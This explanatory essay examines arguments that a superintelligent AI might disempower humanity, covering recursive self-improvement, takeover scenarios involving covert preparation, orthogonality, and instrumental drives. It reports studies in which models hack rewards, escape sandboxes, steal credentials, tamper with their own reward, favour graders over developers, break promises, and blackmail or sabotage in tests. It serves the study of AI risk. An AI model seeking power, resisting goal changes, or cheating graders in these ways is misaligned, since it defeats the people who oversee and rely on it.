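Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a much larger speed-up, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, and the company was moving only twice as fast, something else was severely slowing it down. It is more likely that they overestimated their gains. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey of this kind, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

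METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, according to its conclusion as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

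## Whether greater intelligence would give an AI power over humanity

If an AI improved itself far past human level and its goals gave people no weight, people could still unplug it or fine the company that runs it, unless it could overpower them. The indifference argument depends on the AI having that power. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. A diagram of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists "superpower" as a separate premise, beside orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The premise is that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. Most of the dispute is about how an AI would use the cognitive means to gain the physical ones.

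### Limits far above the brain

A superintelligence's capability would have limits, though people sometimes call it "unbounded". The essay *The Power of Intelligence* treats even an AI with arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory as bound by physical law. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) adds constraints from economics and computational complexity. However intelligent it was, an AI could not send a signal faster than light or win a lost chess position against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

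Advocates need only the weaker claim that these limits lie far above the human brain. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI wouldn't think ten million times faster, because a language model performs billions of operations to produce one word, but current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person. Size is another advantage. The human birth canal limited how large a brain evolution could produce, while developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. A company that has trained one AI can also run as many copies as it has chips for, all starting with the same knowledge and able to share what they learn.

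MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that AI can quickly go from below human ability to above it. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go is an unusually easy case because its rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games against itself without interacting with the outside world.

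AI has also overtaken experts on problems in science and engineering. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any rival, often with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. It had learned from publicly available data. Nielsen also cites AlphaChip, a DeepMind system that has helped design several generations of Google's AI chips. In hours, it produces layouts at least as good as those that take human engineers weeks or months. So experts' failure to find a way to do something is weak evidence that an AI couldn't do it. Still, both systems perform narrow tasks that people had defined precisely, and neither task gives an AI control over a factory or an army.

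### What a decisive advantage would take

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. How much advantage this takes depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from later attacks. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Extinction falls somewhere between the two, because killing everyone is far harder than killing hundreds of millions, but an AI could do it without surviving to rule the world.

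Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control: self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI with only the first could improve its own intelligence to develop the others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six would therefore have power over humanity almost by definition, but the list doesn't show that any AI would acquire them.

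Bostrom expects greater intelligence to give an AI power over humanity because slightly better brains gave humans enormous power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review that a much larger increase in brain size had come earlier in human evolution and brought no such gain. He also questioned Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would be to a person as a person is to a mouse, asking what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

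Advocates can answer that brains had to pass a threshold before people could accumulate knowledge over generations. On this account, human power comes from culture at least as much as from individual intelligence. One member of the reading group argued that a human of 20,000 years ago was closer in capability to a chimpanzee than to a modern person with the internet, although another pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If accumulated knowledge is what matters, an AI doesn't have to wait thousands of years for it, because much of it is in the training data. But the AI would start without the farms, factories and armies that people also accumulated.

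That gap is easiest to see in money. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another discussion from the reading group, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be worth $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked that even this is a modest fraction of the total, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The required multiple has fallen as AI companies have grown. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold rise to reach $10 trillion.

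An AI could steal, or concentrate on whatever would disable its opponents, so it might not have to outproduce everyone. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs. He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might come to hold 90%. This would give it a decisive advantage only if the change was fast and surprised people. Otherwise, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The second premise of the indifference argument therefore depends heavily on the first.

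Small groups have sometimes defeated large ones. Cortés and Pizarro, for example, each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Members of the reading group objected that epidemics had weakened the Aztecs and Incas, and that many local people fought on the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. This scenario differs from the usual picture of robots fighting humans. It also means that the AI would depend for a while on human allies, who could change their minds.

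The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a less clear case. One participant thought that the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. In any case the United States didn't try. Bostrom argues that many of the reasons for such restraint would not apply to an AI, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that could double it. An AI whose goal was worth twice as much with twice the resources would have no objection to that bet, and would accept it at slightly better odds. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that the prospect of near-absolute power also makes it easier to predict that an AI would seek power, as discussed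 in "Why most goals would favour acquiring resources".)

### "Intelligence is not power"

In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition had confused intelligence with power. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and physicists don't run the world. Presidents are powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them.

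This is a good objection to the idea that one brilliant mind could outwit everybody, but a weaker one to the idea that AI could gain power over people, because the cooperation could come from other AIs. A dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order. An AI with enough copies and machines could fill those posts itself. One of Patel's readers similarly argued that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share memories. Patel doesn't expect people to remain dominant either. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways".

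The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that intelligence is hard to define, let alone measure on a single scale, and that the thing to study is power, the ability to modify one's environment. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that size is also hard to define, and that a long, thin snake may or may not be larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is.

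Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. By the same reasoning, an AI might design a better power station in an afternoon, but local opposition could delay planning permission for years.

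The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without needing their hospitals' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this kind of evidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They write that an American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

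Both sides could be right about doctors without settling whether an AI could overpower people. Planning laws and drug regulators slow down companies that intend to obey them, but they would slow down an AI working against people only if people noticed and could enforce the rules. Bostrom's takeover story includes a stage of "covert preparation" in which the AI pretends to be cooperative. Narayanan and Kapoor make a case on safety that is largely separate from their case on economic effects. They argue that people can keep control of AI even without giving it the right goals, and they think this doesn't look particularly hard. Slow adoption gives people useful time, but whether they stay in charge depends on whether their methods of control work against something more capable than they are.

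The need for experiments is a harder obstacle to overcome. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn on the roads while they still drove badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same constraint in medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge requires trials on people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because their software learned inefficiently, and that a better AI could learn from less experience.

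That is convincing about driving but less so about medicine. If a drug is supposed to add five years to people's lives, testing it directly takes at least five years, however quickly the researcher thinks. A superintelligence could rule out more candidates beforehand and learn more from each trial, but it couldn't make the patients age faster. How much this delay would protect people depends on what the AI needs to find out, since an AI that relied on well-understood technology would need few slow experiments.

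Some systems are also hard to predict. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes tasks like chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, from tasks where performance is limited by the task itself or by what anyone knows. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

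In its reply, the AI Futures Project notes that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this misses their point, because they are comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI. That comparison makes sense in a forecasting contest, but in a conflict between people and AI, it assumes that people would keep control of the tools. Unpredictability would also hamper both sides, so the AI would only have to cope with it better than its opponents, for instance by noticing sooner that a plan had failed.

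Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that an AI cannot remove external limits on its power by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Nielsen worries about relying on institutions to deal with problems as they arise, although he considers this the sceptics' best reply. The approach has worked for thousands of innovations, but it requires capabilities to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Senior officials can also misjudge a new technology, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was a former physics teacher and the most senior officer in the American armed forces.

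### Whether one AI would pull ahead

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very rapid rise in capability.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave an audience its first look at a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing.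 The team lost most of its funding a few years later and did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson argued that the best competitor gets further ahead of the rest if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. The lead is smaller if competitors need supplies from one another, or can learn what the others are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival on Earth. Farming and industry made their pioneers rich, but many others were able to catch up. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

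Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work a little easier without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI improves what does the work. He also pointed out that many people can use a good design at once, while only one user can use a given piece of computing power at a time. An AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

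So far, events have looked more like Hanson's view, with several companies having AI systems of similar ability. Grace observed that a project gets most of its improvements from the outside world until it can generate most of them itself, which suggests that the outside world improves about as fast during that period. But the disagreement was mainly about what happens once an AI can generate most of its own improvements, and none can yet.

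A short lead could then become a large one. Suppose two companies are three months apart and AI software doubles in efficiency every three months, so the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If the leader automates its research and progress becomes eight times as fast, as in Forethought's median guess, its software doubles eight times before the rival reaches the same stage. It would then be 256 times as efficient as the rival's. Even with a tenth of the world's AI chips, the leader could do about 28 times as much AI work as everyone else combined.

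This calculation favours Yudkowsky in two ways. It assumes that the faster pace lasts for three months, which a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader during that time. Stolen software or a departing employee could shorten the lead to weeks. With a two-week lag, the leader's software would be only about two and a half times as efficient as the rival's. Whether one AI would pull ahead therefore depends heavily on secrecy, as Hanson's list implies.

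### What many competing AIs would change

If no AI gets a decisive lead, the AIs might keep one another in check. Omohundro proposed something like this in a 2007 talk at Stanford. He said that people probably could not monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but other AIs could. Under his proposal, a large population of AIs and people would live under a constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it.

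This would protect people only if the constitution included them and the AIs wanted to enforce that part. An AI that gives people no weight may still oppose a rival's attack on them, to keep its trading partners or to stop the rival from becoming too strong, but those strategic reasons could disappear. Nielsen mentions colonial powers that destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples, often out of indifference, because those peoples were inconvenient and unable to stop them. The colonial powers competed fiercely and sometimes went to war with one another, but they also made treaties dividing up land where other people lived.

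A system of property law might protect people better than a balance of power. AIs that trade with one another would need courts and contracts, and might hesitate to confiscate people's property for fear that their own would be taken next. This is a reason for hope, though settlers often had courts that enforced contracts among themselves and did little for the people they had displaced. The differences between the AIs would also matter, because a million copies of one model would have little reason to restrain one another if they all had the same goals.

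Competition could even increase the danger. Sotala suggests that an AI might turn against its creators before it could take over the world, in case a more powerful AI did so first. In an earlier essay, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he described a more gradual route, in which companies give AIs control over more and more decisions, these AIs make up a growing share of the economy, and the incentive to hand over more control gets stronger. Together, the AIs could gain a decisive advantage over people even if no single AI had one over the others.

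## Why an AI's goals might give people no weight

An AI able to overpower everyone would be harmless, and perhaps very useful, if it wanted what was good for people. Proponents of the indifference argument therefore need a reason to think the AI might not want this. The oldest is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". A brilliant AI might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

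Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is equally useful for any end. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program plays to lose, but it still looks just as many moves ahead. The words "more or less" allow for a few odd cases. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

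### What is possible and what is likely

The thesis supports the claim that a highly intelligent agent with no concern for people could exist, but not that developers are likely to build one. Similarly, most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would collapse under a lorry, but most bridges stand because engineers don't choose their designs at random.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo" between the two claims that makes hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments justify. The complaint is fair against anyone who infers danger from orthogonality alone. Bostrom, however, separately argued that bad goals are likely because an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values. That was plausible when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand, since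 a programmer can define a grain of sand but nobody can write down a complete definition of fairness. Developers now train AI systems instead, so the argument that bad goals are likely has to be about training.

The orthogonality thesis still matters, because if it were false, people might be able to rely on a superintelligence to correct its own goals.

### Whether a superintelligence would see that killing people is wrong

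One objection is that a superintelligence would refrain from killing everyone once it learned that doing so is wrong. If there are moral truths and this is one of them, a superintelligence would presumably discover it, just as it would discover truths of physics.

Bostrom's reply starts from the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, an AI could know that killing people is wrong and have no desire to avoid doing wrong. The orthogonality thesis could still be true even if Hume was mistaken. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday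 over the mildest ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but it wouldn't stop him from planning the rest of his life well.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises and accept both. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second, known as orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In the first premise, an AI would escape control because of its general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities to a greater degree. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People with general intelligence can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect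 that a generally intelligent AI would keep a foolish or monstrous goal.

Müller and Cannon point out that chess and Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think these things could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

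In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that there is no such line. The program could consider every one of these thoughts without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If the program values only winning at Go, then "better" means "more wins" to it, and "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false. People could define "better" without reference to the program's goal, for example as less suffering. The program could then agree that killing everyone is worse in that sense, but it would be indifferent to that.

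Reflecting on its own goal wouldn't necessarily change this, because an agent can judge a new goal only by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be to keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because that leads to more paperclips. Even this reasoning about goals is instrumental, so both premises can use the same sense of "intelligence".

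This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that a real AI would have a single fixed goal by which it judged everything else. Häggström admits some circularity in assuming that stable final goals are possible. People mostly don't seem to have such a goal. They weigh their desires against each other and sometimes change their minds about what they want from life. An AI might do the same, particularly if it learned from what people have written, but it wouldn't necessarily revise its goals in people's favour.

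Häggström argues that moral truth would protect people only if three contested claims all held: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent who knows them must act on them. If each claim independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Moral truth would also have to favour keeping people alive. If it required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that acted on it might convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

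### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers don't write a final goal into a modern AI. In reinforcement learning, the AI attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the results, and the training process adjusts the AI's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score depends on what the AI does, not why, so training selects goals only through the behaviour they produce.

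Training can go wrong through reward misspecification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. They expected it to finish the race, but as Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) recounts, it found a corner where it could circle indefinitely, collecting power-ups that raised its score.

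In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing but the AI learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its scores could not have revealed the mistake until somebody moved the coin, because running right had always led to it.

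The coin-seeking agent didn't need consciousness or emotions to learn the wrong goal, though many writers assume an AI would. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that speculative and human-like pictures of AI prevailed. In one of the papers, AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The argument from training doesn't depend on whether that story is plausible.

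A language model has many more possible goals than an agent in a simple game. Its goal might be to help the user, or to get a high score from whatever is grading it. It might even have an unrelated goal, and seek high scores so that its developers won't modify it. If the grader is always right, models with these three goals could behave identically throughout training.

If the grader is sometimes wrong, training favours the wrong goals. Suppose a grader scores 99 of 100 tasks correctly, but on the other gives full marks to a wrong answer that looks right. A model that tries to help gets 99 points, while one that tries to please the grader gets 100, as does one with a secret aim of its own. Such errors are hard to avoid because human values are complex, and a grader that has to check many conditions has many chances to overlook one.

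Advocates sometimes add that very many goals would fit the same training record and that few of them give proper weight to people. But counting goals doesn't show how likely each one is, because training doesn't pick a goal at random. It starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from human writing, and it is more likely to produce goals that are easy to build from what the network has learned. Nobody can yet work out from theory which goals those are, so experiments are the best guide.

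### What a model learns when cheating pays

Developers call it reward hacking when an AI gets a high score without doing the task as they intended. The boat did this harmlessly. More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on coding exercises might also learn something more general, such as to do whatever gets a high score.

In 2025, the researcher Owain Evans and colleagues found that narrow training can have broad effects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026). They trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. It told a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Evans called this "emergent misalignment". But the effect depended on context, since a model could write insecure code for a cybersecurity class without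 becoming immoral elsewhere.

That model learned from examples of bad conduct, not from rewards for cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such rewards in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. They considered the resulting model a plausible example of what an ordinary training run might produce if the company made little effort to prevent cheating.

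The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, did far more than cheat at exercises. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. In one simulation, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the rewards for cheating caused the change.

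Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it saw no grader and misconduct would not raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or cared about reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten describes this as potentially very good news, because the damage stayed within tasks that looked like tests. The result is mixed evidence for the indifference argument, since the model gave outsiders' interests less weight than a high score but showed no long-term goal. Its good behaviour outside those tasks also made the problem very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

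Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for the same motive in models that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. They took several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded one coding style while OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. If each copy writes in the style its graders supposedly reward, the difference between the copies measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preferences over its developers'.

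The difference grew as training went on. It stayed small when the documents set users against developers instead, so the model had become more sensitive to graders specifically. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on. Another late version was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray line of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

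Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, made this pattern central to his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. According to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. In the next step of his reasoning, reported in Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an AI may begin to treat the restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its assigned goal. The AI would be indifferent to people rather than hostile, since it would oppose them only because they kept it from getting a high score.

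Models often do not describe their cheating as wrong, even in their own reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites research in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This may help explain why cheating did not make Hacker-Opus act like a villain in ordinary conversation. It also means that a model could do serious harm without ever regarding its actions as bad.

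The newest models cheat much less. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while some competitors exceeded 10%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Their behaviour has improved, and perhaps their goals have too. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, an aligned model and one that seeks reward can look identical while a grader is watching. Training against cheating might remove the desire for high scores, or it might only teach the model that cheating no longer earns them.

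### Whether understanding people is enough

The case that an AI is unlikely to have the wrong goals is much stronger for language models than for the AIs that Bostrom imagined in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once described a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to such mistakes, because they understand morality well and so understand what people mean by their instructions.

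Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He thinks an instruction like Russell's is dangerous only when given to a machine that understands it as crudely as a line of code.

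In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without extra training, a model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about ten thousand similar situations in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

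They then tried conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. The AI faced no temptation of its own, yet these conversations produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. Unlike the agent in the coin game, which learned something too narrow to work in a new setting, the language model learned a principle in one setting and applied it in another. The experiment with insecure code may be encouraging for the same reason, because if a few bad examples can make a model broadly bad, a few good ones might make it broadly good. Astral Codex Ten reports that even Yudkowsky was among those who saw this possibility.

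Advocates of the indifference argument reply that understanding values is different from holding them. A successful con artist, for example, understands what other people care about. GPT-4o might have refused because it cares about cancer patients, or because it has learned which answers people approve of. Hacker-Opus is a stronger example, since it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but a prompt that said it would be graded could draw it into such misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues also recognise that a model could memorise a document about its values without internalising them.

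The reply is correct, but understanding still helps. A model can't learn to value human welfare without a concept of it, and a language model has a detailed one before anyone begins to train its conduct. This weakens Bostrom's reason for expecting simple goals. But the model can also form a detailed concept of what graders reward. Training could lead it to pursue either human welfare or what graders reward, and mistakes in grading favour the latter.

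### How wrong the goals would have to be

Almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad's example is an AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity to make people drink more of it, so the fact that training is imperfect doesn't by itself mean that it is dangerous.

According to Thorstad, the argument needs one of two much stronger claims. The first, "catastrophic underweighting", is that the AI regards some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The second, "rapid swamping", is that the AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowering humanity.

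An AI's other goals can outweigh its concern for people even if it gives them considerable weight. Suppose an AI assigns one point to each unit of its project and minus one billion points to the disempowerment of humanity. It would leave people in charge if pushing them aside gained it a million extra units, but not if doing so gained it a trillion, even though it cares about them equally in both cases. An AI with the same penalty whose project could never be worth more than 500 million points in total would leave people in charge in both cases. Whether an AI's concern for people is adequate therefore depends on what else it wants and how much of that it could get.

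Thorstad argues that existing examples of misgeneralisation don't come close to showing such extreme misalignment. Many involve very simple systems. In one, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

Hacker-Opus, which appeared two months after Thorstad's paper, is harder to dismiss as a toy example. It was a large language model with a good grasp of ethics, and it would harm outsiders to score well. But stealing an answer key is far less extreme than accepting the disempowerment of humanity, and the model showed no sign of pursuing any goal after the task ended. The experiments show that severe misalignment is a realistic result of careless training, but they don't establish MIRI's stronger claim that a superintelligence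 is very likely to have the wrong goals.

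## Why most goals would favour acquiring resources

The fourth premise of the indifference argument is that an AI would have a use for more energy, matter and computing power almost whatever its goals were, because these help with so many projects. People also need energy and matter to live. The premise is therefore a reason to think that an AI whose goals gave people no weight wouldn't remain harmless. Without it, an AI that cared only about the digits of pi, for example, might calculate them forever on the computer it already had and never harm anyone.

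### The informal argument

Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He argued that an AI would try to understand and improve itself, protect itself from harm and its goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom has a similar list of convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

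An AI that no longer exists can't work towards its goal. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If someone changes an AI's goal, it will work towards something else, and the original goal will probably fare worse. A more intelligent AI finds better plans, and better technology lets it carry out plans that were out of reach before. Resources are useful because every plan consumes some. Machines need energy to run and matter to build, and calculation needs chips.

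This reasoning doesn't depend on a particular final goal, so it should apply even to AIs whose goals have nothing in common, such as one that wants to know as many digits of pi as possible and another that wants coral reefs to flourish.

| Instrumental goal | Use to the pi AI | Use to the reef AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Nobody else would carry on the calculation for long | Nobody else would always put the reefs first |
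| Goal preservation | With a new goal, it would stop calculating | With a new goal, it might let the reefs die |
| Self-improvement | A faster algorithm gives more digits | A better model of the ocean saves more coral |
| Resources | Chips and electricity | Ships, breeding tanks and energy to cool the water |

An AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that protects coral reefs would both have a use for a large power station, and neither would be hostile to the people whose homes the station supplies. Many people would applaud the reef AI's goal, but that AI might come into conflict with people sooner, because fishing fleets and coastal cities damage reefs and don't interfere with calculating pi.

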